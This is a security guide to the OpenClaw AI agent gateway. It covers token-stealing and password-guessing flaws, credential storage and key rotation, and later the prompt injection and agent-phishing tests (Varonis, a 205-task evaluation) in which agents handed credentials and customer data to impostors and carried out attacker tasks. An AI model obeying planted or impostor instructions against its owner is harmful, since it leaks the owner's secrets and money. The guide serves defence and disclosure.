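Most gateways visible to Censys in early 2026 required a token, so an attacker who found a gateway still had to get past the login. Researchers soon published two ways to get past it through the owner's web browser. CVE-2026-25253 made the control page send its token to an attacker's server. ClawJacked let a web page guess the gateway's password. Both attacks worked even against gateways that listened only on loopback, and OpenClaw has since fixed both flaws.

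### What the token allows

OpenClaw groups a connected client's permissions into scopes. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, the read scope lets a client see the gateway's status, logs and past conversations. The write scope lets it send messages to the agent, use the agent's tools and pass ordinary commands to nodes. Other scopes let a client approve commands that are waiting for confirmation, or pair new devices. The admin scope includes all of these permissions and adds control of the gateway's settings.

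An owner can restrict a paired device to some of these scopes, but the gateway token has no such limit. OpenClaw treats anyone who presents the token or password as a trusted operator. Some of the gateway's web addresses, including one for running tools directly, give that caller the full default set of scopes even if the request asks for fewer. If an owner gives the token to a monitoring script that only checks whether the agent is running, anyone who steals the token from the script can use the agent's tools.

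Control of the settings is especially dangerous because the gateway's main protections are settings. An intruder with the admin scope can turn off the confirmation step for commands, make them run on the server instead of in the sandbox, and approve a new node that runs system commands. The control page can also edit the approval rules on nodes, so an intruder may be able to loosen a paired Mac's restrictions before sending it commands.

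The agent has less control over these settings than someone with the token. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance, the agent's configuration tool can't change the rules for approving commands. An attacker who sends the agent a malicious email therefore can't use that tool to turn approvals off, but one who steals the token can turn them off directly.

### Tokens, passwords, proxies and paired devices

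OpenClaw has four main ways to authenticate a client.

| Method | What the gateway checks | What an attacker needs | How the owner cuts off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A long random string | A copy of the string | Replace the token |
| Password | A string, often one a person chose | A copy or a correct guess | Replace the password |
| Trusted proxy | A user name from the proxy | The user's login at the proxy, or a way to imitate the proxy | Block the user at the proxy |
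| Paired device | A device token and a signature from the device's private key | Both the device token and the key | Revoke that device's token |

A token and a password give the same powers, and OpenClaw recommends a token for most setups. In May 2026, the control page kept a token until the browser tab closed but held a password only in memory, so reloading the page would clear the password.

OpenClaw rejects a configuration that combines trusted-proxy mode with a gateway token, because loopback requests could then authenticate by the wrong method without the owner noticing. Trusted-proxy mode leaves no shared token for an attacker to steal, but a malicious web page may be able to use the owner's existing login at the proxy. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), a March advisory, describes a flaw that let untrusted websites gain admin access this way.

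A paired device connects with its private key and a device token, which OpenClaw ties to that device and the permissions the owner approved. The owner must approve any additional permissions. If a phone is lost, the owner can revoke its access without changing the login for every other device.

Pairing doesn't protect against malware that copies both the device token and the key. A browser keeps its device identity in its own data, so someone who steals the whole browser profile may get everything needed to connect. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway also skipped the pairing check if a connection included a token, without verifying that the token was valid. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) gives that flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

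### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

The control page can connect to a gateway on a different machine from the one that served the page. For convenience, OpenClaw let a link to the page specify the gateway's address. Before version 2026.1.29, the page saved that address without checking it, connected immediately and sent the token it had stored for the owner's real gateway.

An attacker could make a link that opened the owner's control page but named the attacker's server as the gateway. When the owner clicked it, the page sent the owner's gateway token to the attacker. The security company depthfirst found the flaw with an automated code scanner and described it in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). The scanner followed the gateway address through three parts of the code, each of which looked safe on its own.

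A stronger token would not have prevented the theft, because the control page sent the complete token to the attacker's server and the attacker didn't have to guess it. Encrypting the connection would not have helped either, since that server would have decrypted the message.

If the gateway was open to the internet, the attacker could now use the token to log in directly. A gateway on loopback (127.0.0.1) was harder to reach because it accepted connections only from its own machine. depthfirst got around this with a second flaw, in how the gateway handled connections from browsers.

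A browser's same-origin policy normally stops a page on one website from reading data on another. An origin is a site's protocol, host name and port. The policy doesn't block WebSocket connections. The browser sends the server the origin of the page opening the connection, and the server must decide whether to accept it. OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any origin.

The attacker's page could therefore use the owner's browser to reach the gateway on loopback and log in with the token it had just stolen. With the token's ordinary permissions, depthfirst then turned off command approvals, made commands run outside the sandbox, and ran a command on the gateway's machine. It didn't need to find a flaw in the sandbox itself. The attack took milliseconds after the owner opened the page, and the owner didn't have to type or approve anything.

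depthfirst described command approvals as on by default at the time. With the May defaults, which left approvals off, the attacker would have had one less protection to disable.

The attack worked only in a browser where the owner had already logged in to the control page. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

On a rented server, the risk depended partly on how the owner connected. If the owner used an SSH tunnel with OpenClaw's default port, an attacker could guess the gateway's loopback address on the laptop and try the attack while the tunnel was open. Any commands the attacker sent would run on the rented server. If the owner used a private Tailscale address, the attacker would first have to learn the control page's address, because the malicious link had to open that page.

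### How OpenClaw fixed the token leak

Version 2026.1.29 added a confirmation prompt when a link would change the gateway address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected. The prompt stops the page from sending the token automatically, but an owner who approves the wrong address could still expose it.

Later updates made the gateway check where browser connections came from. According to *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, an analysis by the security company SonicWall, the gateway rejects a connection if its origin is missing or invalid. It accepts a connection only if the origin's host matches the gateway's own, the origin is on the owner's list of allowed sites, or both the page and the gateway are on loopback.

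These rules block an ordinary malicious website because a page's scripts cannot change the origin label that the browser adds. They don't protect against every local threat, because a page served by another program on the same machine would also have a loopback origin, and a program that isn't a browser can send any label.

By May 2026, OpenClaw had also changed how the control page handled saved logins. When a link supplies a gateway address, the owner now has to provide that gateway's token or password explicitly. The page also ignores gateway addresses from links when another website has embedded the page in a frame, which prevents a malicious site from hiding the control page under something harmless and tricking the owner into clicking the confirmation.

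### Other ways OpenClaw leaked its credentials

Even without a malicious link, OpenClaw's Mac app exposed the gateway token and password by putting them in the control page's web address when it opened the page. The control page then saved the token in persistent browser storage, according to GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026). Browser histories and server logs can record web addresses, so someone could later find the credentials there without attacking the gateway.

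The current control page still accepts a token in a link, but OpenClaw recommends putting it after a # sign, in the part of the address that browsers don't send to the server. The page accepts the older form as a fallback, and removes the token from the address after reading it.

CVE-2026-25253 came from sending a credential to an address someone else had chosen. OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) describes the same mistake in the setup process for remote gateways. If the owner refused to trust an address that an attacker had supplied, OpenClaw could keep the address anyway and send the gateway credentials to it.

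In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported that the model could choose a loopback address, and OpenClaw would send an action and the gateway's credentials to it. An attacker would probably have needed a program listening at that address to collect the credentials. That makes the flaw harder to exploit than a link to an outside server, but if a machine runs several programs, one of them might not be trustworthy.

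### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw known as ClawJacked. In its scenario, the owner runs a password-protected gateway on a laptop and visits a malicious website. A script on the site then connects to the gateway through the browser and starts guessing the password. The attacker doesn't need a stolen token or a link to the control page.

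By late February, the gateway checked the origin of some browser connections. However, according to GCVE's *GHSA-JMMG-JQC7-5QF4* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory, the gateway skipped this check for certain clients other than the control page. A malicious page could connect by identifying itself as one of those clients.

The gateway limited failed logins from other addresses but exempted loopback connections, so it didn't slow down, count or log wrong guesses from the same machine. In its tests, Oasis Security made hundreds of guesses a second from a web page.

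Once the page had the password, it could pair with the gateway without the owner seeing a request, because the gateway automatically approved loopback devices. The page then had admin access and could read the configuration and logs, list the owner's other devices and send orders to the agent. Oasis Security demonstrated the attack from an unrelated website and conversed with the agent. An attacker could have told the agent, for example, to search the owner's Slack history for API keys.

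### How long guessing takes

The following times assume 300 guesses a second and no limit on failed attempts. On average, the attacker finds a randomly chosen value after trying half the possibilities.

| Secret | Possible values | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a list of 10,000 words | 10,000 | 17 seconds |
| Random choice from a list of one million passwords | 1,000,000 | 28 minutes |
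| Eight random lower-case letters | About 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 11 years |
| Random 128-bit token | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ years |

At 300 guesses per second, trying the entire 10,000-word list takes about 33 seconds. An owner could easily leave a malicious page open that long. People tend to choose common passwords, which an attacker would try early. Guessing the one-letter password that Bitsight's test gateway accepted would probably take almost no time.

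An attacker guessing the 128-bit token would have to try half of the possible values on average, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. At 300 guesses a second, this would take about 1.8 × 10²⁸ years. Even if the attacker could guess a million times faster, it would still take about 10²² years on average. This applies only to a token that a computer generated at random. If a person sets the token to a short, common word, it will be as easy to guess as a password.

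A limit on failed attempts makes a weak password much harder to guess. At ten guesses a minute, trying the whole 10,000-word list would take almost 17 hours instead of 33 seconds, and the owner would have to keep the malicious page open for most of that time.

### The ClawJacked fix and its severity

OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Oasis Security's report. According to GCVE, the gateway now checks the origin of all direct browser connections, limits their failed logins even on loopback, and no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the control page.

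By May, OpenClaw counted failed browser logins on loopback separately for each origin, so wrong guesses from a malicious site don't lock the owner out of the real control page. Other programs on the machine can still be exempt from the login limit, so a random token remains safer than a memorable password.

Published accounts differ on how serious ClawJacked was. Oasis Security wrote that any website could silently take over an agent, and that the OpenClaw team had rated the flaw as high severity. OpenClaw's advisory has a moderate rating and describes the problem as "serious, but conditional". The US government's National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-32025 Detail*) lists a rating of 7.5 (high) from the security company VulnCheck.

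The advisory is more specific, limiting the risk to owners who used a gateway password that an attacker could realistically guess and who opened a malicious page. OpenClaw's setup usually generates a token, so many owners would have been safe without changing anything. But Oasis Security's description was accurate for owners who had chosen a common password, because visiting a website could be enough to lose control of the agent.

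ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253 both used the owner's browser to reach loopback, but a random token would have stopped only ClawJacked. An owner who installed version 2026.1.29 to fix CVE-2026-25253, the token leak, could remain vulnerable to ClawJacked until installing 2026.2.25.

### How to replace a stolen token

An owner who suspects theft should update OpenClaw before replacing, or rotating, the token. Otherwise the same flaw might expose the new one. OpenClaw's procedure then has four steps:

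1. Set a new token or password.
2. Restart the gateway.
3. Update the remote clients that used the old one.
4. Check that the old one no longer works.

The last step can reveal that the owner changed the wrong setting. OpenClaw has a separate setting for the token that a client sends to a remote gateway, and changing it doesn't change the token that the gateway accepts.

The restart matters because changing the token doesn't necessarily disconnect someone who used the old one. The gateway checks the token when a WebSocket connection opens. OSV's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) reports that in versions up to 2026.4.1, existing sessions continued after the owner replaced the gateway token. An intruder who was already connected could keep reading messages and giving orders. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.8.

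Device tokens had the same problem before version 2026.3.31, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026). In another case, the gateway could even accept new connections with the old token if the owner kept the token outside the main configuration and replaced it there. The running gateway kept using the copy it had read at startup, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026). A restart closes the open connections and makes the gateway read the new token.

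Replacing the gateway token leaves paired devices with access, because they have their own tokens. Newer versions disconnect sessions that used the old gateway token but keep device-token sessions open. An intruder who paired a device, as in the ClawJacked attack, could therefore keep connecting after the owner changed the password and restarted the gateway.

The owner should check the list of paired devices, remove any unfamiliar ones and revoke their tokens. One computer can appear several times, because each browser profile counts as a separate device and clearing a browser's data creates a new identity. If the owner can't tell which entries are genuine, it is safer to remove them all and pair the known devices again. The owner should also check the approval and sandbox settings, since a new token doesn't restore protections an intruder turned off.

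## Where API keys and account credentials are kept and how to limit their loss

Replacing the gateway token doesn't cancel any other keys an intruder copied from the gateway. The owner has to cancel each one at the service that issued it.

### The credentials a typical agent holds

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in OpenClaw's folder may contain secrets or private data. The table lists current storage locations and typical lifetimes, but each service sets its own lifetimes.

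| Credential | Where it is stored | How long it works | What a thief can do | How the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | The agent's database, the configuration file or an environment variable | Usually until someone deletes it | Use models at the owner's expense | Delete the key in the provider's console |
| Telegram, Discord or Slack bot token | The configuration file or an environment variable | Usually until someone replaces it | Read messages the bot receives and write as the bot | Issue a new token at the chat service |
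| Email OAuth token | OpenClaw's main database or the mail program's own files | Often an hour, but renewable for months | Anything the owner allowed the agent to do with the mailbox | Remove the app's access in the email account's settings |
| WhatsApp session | A file in the credentials folder | Until someone unlinks the device or the phone is offline for a long time | Read and send messages from the account | Log out the linked device on the phone |
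| Cloud key | Wherever the owner put it | Hours for a temporary key, otherwise until someone deletes it | Anything the key permits, such as renting or deleting servers | Disable the key in the cloud console |

A mail program usually uses a short-lived access token to read the mailbox and a refresh token to get new access tokens. A thief with the refresh token can keep reading mail long after the first access token expires. Email access is especially valuable to a thief because many other services send password-reset links by email.

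### Copies in transcripts, memory and backups

Secrets also end up in files not meant to store them. A password the owner pastes into the chat, or a key that a command prints, can end up in the transcript. The agent may also write the password into its memory files. OpenClaw always masks the secrets it recognises in its logs and transcripts, and owners can add patterns, but it could still miss a password with no recognisable form.

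In May 2026 OpenClaw kept each agent's model keys in a JSON text file. Current versions read that file only to move its contents into a database, but the old file may still be on the disk after an upgrade, along with archived transcripts from before version 2.0. Sandbox folders can also accumulate copies of files the agent has used. Pogorelec notes that the control page stores part of a transcript unencrypted in the browser profile on the owner's laptop.

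Backups put many of these secrets in one place. OpenClaw's *Backup* describes an archive that contains the configuration, model logins, chat credentials and sessions. An owner who copies the archive to a laptop or shared drive has to protect it there too. Deleting every copy of a key is difficult, but revoking the key makes every copy useless.

### The malware theft of February 2026

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and valuable files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that one had stolen a user's OpenClaw files. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since 2018.

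The stolen configuration file contained the user's email address and gateway token. The malware also took the files that held the agent's personality and memory, and the private key that identified the user's device. Hudson Rock warned that a thief might be able to use the key to pose as that device.

Hudson Rock reported only one case and did not show that anyone had used the stolen data, though it called the theft a milestone. The malware collected files by extension and folder name and had no module specifically for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock gave OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names it looked for. If that folder was on the malware's list, the theft was less accidental than Hudson Rock suggested.

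Vidar infects Windows computers. It would not run on a typical Linux server, but it could infect the owner's laptop, which may hold an SSH key for the server, a paired browser and a downloaded backup. The server itself is exposed to malicious skills. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that used such skills mainly to steal the keys OpenClaw kept in a plaintext file.

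### What thieves do with model keys

A thief can use a model key for their own work or sell access to it. Microsoft sued a group in December 2024, accusing it of using customers' stolen API keys to resell access to Microsoft's AI service. There is little public information about how often this happens to owners of personal agents.

The owner may not notice the extra use at first. A person might send hundreds of prompts a day, but an agent can make thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). If the owner's agent already works through the night, a thief's requests can look like the agent's ordinary activity. The provider may also suspend the owner's account if the thief breaks the provider's rules.

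### File permissions and environment variables

OpenClaw recommends file permissions that let only one account on the server open its folder. These permissions stop other users of the server from reading the keys, but they don't stop the agent if its commands run under the gateway's account, which is the default on the gateway's machine.

NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) describes the same protection in NemoClaw, which keeps keys in a plaintext file.

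An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Putting a key in one can keep it out of the configuration file and its backups. But programs normally pass their variables to the commands they start, so a command the agent runs may be able to print the key. Many owners also load these variables from a plaintext file, which a thief can copy.

OpenClaw ignores model keys in the environment files of any project the agent is working on. Otherwise, a downloaded project could make the agent use an attacker's model account, and the attacker might then see the agent's requests.

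### Secret references

With a secret reference, the configuration file contains only a pointer to the key, so someone who steals only that file doesn't get the key. The gateway fetches the key when it starts and keeps it in memory. The key can come from an environment variable, another file, OpenClaw's own store or a program that opens an outside vault.

Key references are optional, and OpenClaw warns that they reduce the risk only after the owner has moved every supported key and removed the plaintext copies. Its audit command searches for remaining plaintext keys but doesn't cover every copy an owner may have made, so old backups and copied configuration files still need protection.

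References can't hold the WhatsApp session or OAuth logins for models because, according to OpenClaw, these credentials change during use and a reference only reads a fixed value. Both are among the most sensitive items on the server, and they may therefore remain in its ordinary files even after a clean audit.

For model keys that use references, the gateway gives most of its own code an encrypted placeholder and inserts the real key just before the request leaves. This keeps the key out of logs and error messages. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model*, the real key is still in the gateway's memory, and some connections need it earlier.

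### OpenClaw's secret store and outside vaults

OpenClaw now has its own secret store, which holds ordinary environment entries and protected entries. The agent can read the ordinary entries, and its commands receive them as plaintext. Protected entries don't appear in the control page after the owner saves them, and the agent can't list their values.

A protected entry may be unencrypted on disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes the store as an SQLite database with owner-only file permissions and "not an HSM" (a hardware device designed to keep keys from being copied). It doesn't mention encrypting the stored values, and it recommends an outside vault for stronger protection. An owner should therefore treat a copy of the database as a copy of the secrets. The guide also mentions that administrators can retrieve protected values, so an intruder with the gateway's admin scope might be able to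 as well.

The store removes the need to paste keys into chat. When the agent needs a key, it can ask the owner to enter it in a masked box on the control page. On Telegram or Discord, OpenClaw sends a link to that box and does not accept the key as a chat reply. The box also lists the websites where the agent proposes to use the key. The owner should check this list, since a malicious email could lead the agent to propose the wrong site.

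An outside vault such as 1Password, Bitwarden or HashiCorp Vault keeps API keys out of OpenClaw's files. The gateway runs a small program that logs in to the vault and fetches the keys. This makes it easier to replace a key in one place, but the gateway must reload its secrets before it uses the new one.

The gateway needs a credential to open the vault, and that credential has to be available on the server for the agent to restart without help. If the agent can read that credential, it can fetch the same keys as the gateway. The owner can limit the damage by creating a vault login that opens only the agent's entries and not the family's bank passwords.

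### Why encryption doesn't keep a key from the agent

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated OpenClaw's plaintext storage of credentials as a critical threat and recommended storing them in the operating system's keychain. Encryption would help against someone who gets only the files, but much less against an agent that can run commands.

If the owner encrypts the server's whole disk, a thief who takes it while the server is off can't read it. Once the server is running, the operating system decrypts files for every program allowed to open them, so a command run by the agent gets readable text, just as the gateway does.

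Encrypting the key file separately doesn't necessarily help. The gateway has to decrypt it after an unattended restart, so the decryption key must be available to the server. An agent running under the gateway's account can often use that key too. The owner could type a password at each restart instead, but the agent would stay offline until then.

Any tool call that a coding agent is permitted to make can use a plaintext secret in the workspace, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. To keep a file from the agent, the owner has to run the agent's commands under a separate account or in a sandbox, without access to that file.

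### Proxies that add the key after the request leaves

A credential-injecting proxy lets the agent use a key without having a copy. In OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the process works as follows:

1. The owner saves a protected key and names the exact websites that may receive it.
2. The agent's command gets a placeholder in place of the key.
3. The command sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy on the server.
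4. The proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

If a malicious email persuades the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker's website, the proxy refuses the request. If the request bypasses the proxy, the attacker receives only the placeholder, which other services won't accept.

The proxy is off by default. It serves only commands that run on the gateway's machine, so commands in OpenClaw's sandbox or on a paired node get neither the keys nor the placeholders. The owner can also limit which websites a command may contact, but a command can bypass the proxy by connecting directly unless a separate firewall blocks it. An approved website could also return the key in its reply, where the agent could read it.

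Other agents use the same method. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that Hermes Agent's Docker sandbox normally contains real API keys, and that the proxy replaces them with its own tokens. NVIDIA (2026) writes that agents in its OpenShell software never see real keys. For model requests, OpenShell removes any credentials the agent supplies and adds the real ones. But NVIDIA also says that credentials are injected into the sandbox when OpenShell creates it, so the owner should check which keys the agent can still read there.

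An agent can misuse a key it never sees. Suppose it handles refunds for a small shop through a payment company, and an attacker emails it an instruction to refund $500 to a stranger. If the agent follows the instruction, it sends the request to the correct website and the proxy adds the key. The payment company receives a valid request from the shop and sends the money.

The proxy has worked as designed, because it checks where the request is going and not whether the owner wanted the refund. It still stops the attacker from taking the key to use later, so the attacker has to keep working through the agent. To prevent the refund, the owner needs a key that cannot issue refunds or a rule that a person must approve them.

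### Separate accounts, narrow permissions and short lifetimes

OpenClaw advises companies to give a shared agent its own accounts and browser profile, and to keep it out of personal Apple and Google accounts. This also makes sense for a personal agent. The owner in the iPad example could create a mailbox for the agent and forward shopping receipts to it. A thief with the token would then get the receipts, but not ten years of email or the password-reset links for the owner's bank. But the agent could no longer search the owner's main mailbox.

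Limiting a credential's permissions can further reduce the harm if it is stolen. A read-only mail token is enough to find a receipt, and a thief can't use it to send mail as the owner. A cloud key may need access to only one folder. WhatsApp doesn't let owners limit a linked device's permissions in this way, so an owner who wants to protect personal conversations needs a separate number for the agent.

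The owner should also create a new model key for the agent. OpenClaw 2.0's setup searches the computer for existing model logins and keys, according to Pogorelec. If the agent reuses one and someone steals it, the owner has to replace it in every program that uses it.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works. If a cloud key expires after an hour, the copy in last week's backup is useless. Expiry gives little protection against an intruder who is still on the server, because the agent keeps collecting new keys and the intruder can take those too.

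### The maximum loss with and without a spending limit

Suppose a thief steals a model API key at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner revokes it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. If the thief sends 30 requests a minute at an assumed cost of 20 cents each, the charges come to $360 an hour.

| Arrangement | Time until the key stops working | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No spending limit | 63 hours, when the owner revokes it | $22,680 |
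| $50 monthly limit | About 8 minutes | $50 |
| $50 monthly limit, with a new month starting on Sunday | About 8 minutes in each month | $100 |
| $50 of prepaid credit, no automatic top-up | About 8 minutes | $50 |
| Prepaid credit with unlimited automatic top-up | 63 hours, when the owner revokes it | $22,680 |

For an uncapped key, the maximum loss is the fastest spending rate the provider allows, multiplied by the time until someone revokes the key. A thief who spent faster could therefore cost the owner more than $22,680. With a monthly limit, the maximum is the limit multiplied by the number of billing months in which the thief has the key. The owner could lose slightly more if the provider is slow to count requests.

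The spending limit has to block requests, because an email alert is little use to an owner who is asleep. It should also apply to the agent's own key or project, so that a theft doesn't stop the owner's other programs. On one of its business plans, Anthropic sells usage credits in advance and stops usage when they run out. It also lets some organisations set monthly limits for individual members, but not every Team customer has this option.

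A low spending limit can interrupt legitimate work. Axios cited a report that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their yearly AI budgets by May. An owner could measure spending in a normal month and set the limit a little above it. A thief could still use up the allowance in minutes and leave the agent without a model until the next month.

### Subscription logins

Some owners connect their agent to a monthly ChatGPT or Claude subscription with an OAuth login instead of an API key. The subscription's limits then cap how much anyone who steals the login can use, unless the owner has enabled extra paid usage. But the thief's usage counts against the owner's allowance, and the provider may restrict use of the login in outside software.

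In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their Claude plans to run outside agents such as OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). In May it announced that subscribers could use such agents again with a separate monthly credit. It paused that change on 15 June, and Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) stated that outside apps would still draw on the normal subscription limits. An October update added monthly API credits to some plans, for use with an API key.

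Anthropic's legal terms are stricter than that notice suggests. As of November 2026, Anthropic did not let outside developers offer Claude logins in their products or send requests through users' subscription credentials. Users could sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with their own subscription. OpenClaw's *OAuth* reports that Anthropic staff approved OpenClaw's way of reusing a Claude Code login, but recommends an API key as the safer choice for regular use.

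OpenAI has been more welcoming. The Next Web reported that Altman announced on 2 May that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there.

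## How messages, web pages and add-ons can turn the agent against its owner

An outsider can also get credentials by writing an email, web page or add-on that leads the agent to use its valid permissions to hand them over. The outsider doesn't need to reach the gateway or copy files from the server.

### An email that asks for a password

Suppose the owner keeps the family's streaming password in a note on the server and lets the agent answer routine email. A stranger writes from an unfamiliar address, claims to be the owner's sister, and asks for the password. The agent finds the note and replies with the password.

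*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a report from the data-security company Varonis, calls this agent phishing, meaning a believable request that the agent acts on before checking who sent it. The report uses "prompt injection" only for instructions planted in material such as a web page or an attachment. The two overlap, since a request for a password is also an instruction. But a filter that looks for planted commands would probably not flag the "sister's" email.

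The owner could stop this attack at several points.

| Point in the attack | Control | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the agent | Sender rules: the agent handles mail only from listed addresses | The attacker has broken into the sister's real account |
| The agent looks for the password | Tool limits: the agent that reads mail can't open notes | The password is also in an old email |
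| The agent sends the reply | Approval: the owner confirms any message to a new address | The owner approves it without checking the address |

OpenClaw's sender list controls who can give the agent orders, but not everything the agent reads while carrying them out. If the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, any email from a stranger reaches the model as part of the owner's task. In group chats, OpenClaw by default passes quoted messages and thread history to the model even if their authors aren't on the list, though the owner can filter these out.

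OpenClaw's command approvals, which are off by default, would catch the reply only if the agent sent it by running a command.

### Varonis's four phishing tests

In June 2026, Varonis published tests of an OpenClaw agent with its own Gmail inbox, which Varonis had filled with fake business data. One part of the agent read incoming mail and planned a response, and another carried out the plan using a browser, a command line and Google's services.

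Varonis tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with two sets of instructions. The generic set covered only productivity, and the strict set added a warning about phishing and a requirement to verify senders before acting.

| Simulated attack | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent request from "Dan", a team lead, for access to a test system | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials |
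| Casual request for the week's customer list | Sent the list | Sent the list |
| Link to claim a $100 gift card | Opened the page and entered a made-up login, then recognised the scam | Blocked it |
| Malicious app asking for access to the Google account | Stopped before granting access | Stopped before granting access |

"Dan" wrote from an outside Gmail account and received cloud keys, database passwords and SSH credentials in plain text. The customer list covered 247 companies. In the app test, by contrast, the agent worked out where Google's login page would send it after login, visited that site and judged it suspicious. Varonis gave the agent only partial credit because visiting a phishing site is itself risky.

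The agent was better at spotting a suspicious website than at questioning a colleague's request. GPT-5.4 was less likely than Gemini 3.1 Pro to enter data on outside sites, but both models were vulnerable to the believable requests.

Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the results show that these leaks can happen but not how often. It says the strict instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates" but doesn't publish the rates. In the table, the instructions changed only the gift-card result. Newer models may also respond differently.

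The strict instructions already told the agent to verify senders, but nothing enforced the rule. Varonis recommends blocking mail to addresses the agent has never corresponded with, or requiring a person's approval for a first message. Software that enforced such a rule could have stopped both leaks whatever the model decided, as long as it didn't count an incoming email alone as prior correspondence.

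### The 205-case evaluation

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested how far an agent would go in helping an attacker. They gave OpenClaw and five products based on it 205 harmful tasks, covering 13 categories of activity in a typical break-in. The table shows how many tasks succeeded overall and in four of those categories. Reconnaissance and discovery mean gathering information about the machine and its network, and exfiltration means sending data out.

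| Agent and model | Reconnaissance (14 tasks) | Discovery (29) | Credential access (14) | Exfiltration (15) | All tasks (205) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 40 (20%) |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 50 (24%) |
| KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 14 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 84 (41%) |
| QClaw, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 113 (55%) |
| AutoClaw, GLM-4.6V | 13 | 22 | 8 | 2 | 102 (50%) |
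| ArkClaw | 7 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 61 (30%) |
| MaxClaw | 7 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 33 (16%) |

Wang and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the stage of the agent's work they affected. With GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw failed 30% of the tasks affecting the input stage and 7% of those affecting the results it returned. With Kimi K2.5, it failed 36% and 20%.

The choice of model affected how well credentials were protected. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 credential tasks, while Kimi K2.5 carried out four, including a search of the server's command history for passwords. The software around the model mattered too. With the same Kimi model, KimiClaw completed 34 more tasks than OpenClaw. It succeeded in eight of the 12 tasks that involved moving to other machines, while OpenClaw succeeded in one. But KimiClaw protected credentials better, so neither product was safer in every respect.

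Most of the published examples are direct commands, not instructions hidden in an email. The evaluation therefore mainly measures what an agent will do once an attacker controls its instructions, and to a lesser extent how easily a stranger can gain that control. In one KimiClaw example, which is closer to prompt injection, comments in a code file redirected the agent when it was asked to review the file.

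The high reconnaissance numbers should also be read with some caution, because many of these tasks used ordinary commands that an owner might reasonably want the agent to run, such as listing the server's network connections. Refusing these commands would make the agent less useful, but running them could help an attacker plan the next step. Filtering for dangerous words is also unreliable, because OpenClaw's model decoded disguised commands and planned to run them.

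### Malicious skills and ClawHavoc

A skill gives an attacker a more direct route, because the owner installs it expecting the agent to follow its instructions. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

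The skills were disguised as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 28 for keeping software up to date. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped its name.

Their professional-looking instructions listed another program that the user had to install first. On Windows, this was an archive containing malware that recorded keystrokes. The archive was password-protected, so antivirus scanners couldn't open it. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded malware that Koi identified as Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and SSH keys. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

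Koi's analysis suggests that ClawHavoc targeted more than the keys in OpenClaw's plaintext file, which Auth0 described as its main target. Most of the campaign's skills installed general-purpose malware. Koi found one skill outside the main campaign, disguised as a weather tool, that specifically read OpenClaw's key file and sent its contents to an outside website.

The ClawHavoc programs were written for Windows and Macs, so they endangered the owner's laptop more than a typical Linux server. The weather skill could work on a laptop or a server. Two other skills could also work on both, and their working code for a prediction market hid a command that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

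By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of over 10,700. These figures don't measure the number of victims. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a later count reported by the security company Acronis. The two counts may overlap, so they can't be added together.

### How ClawHub's screening changed

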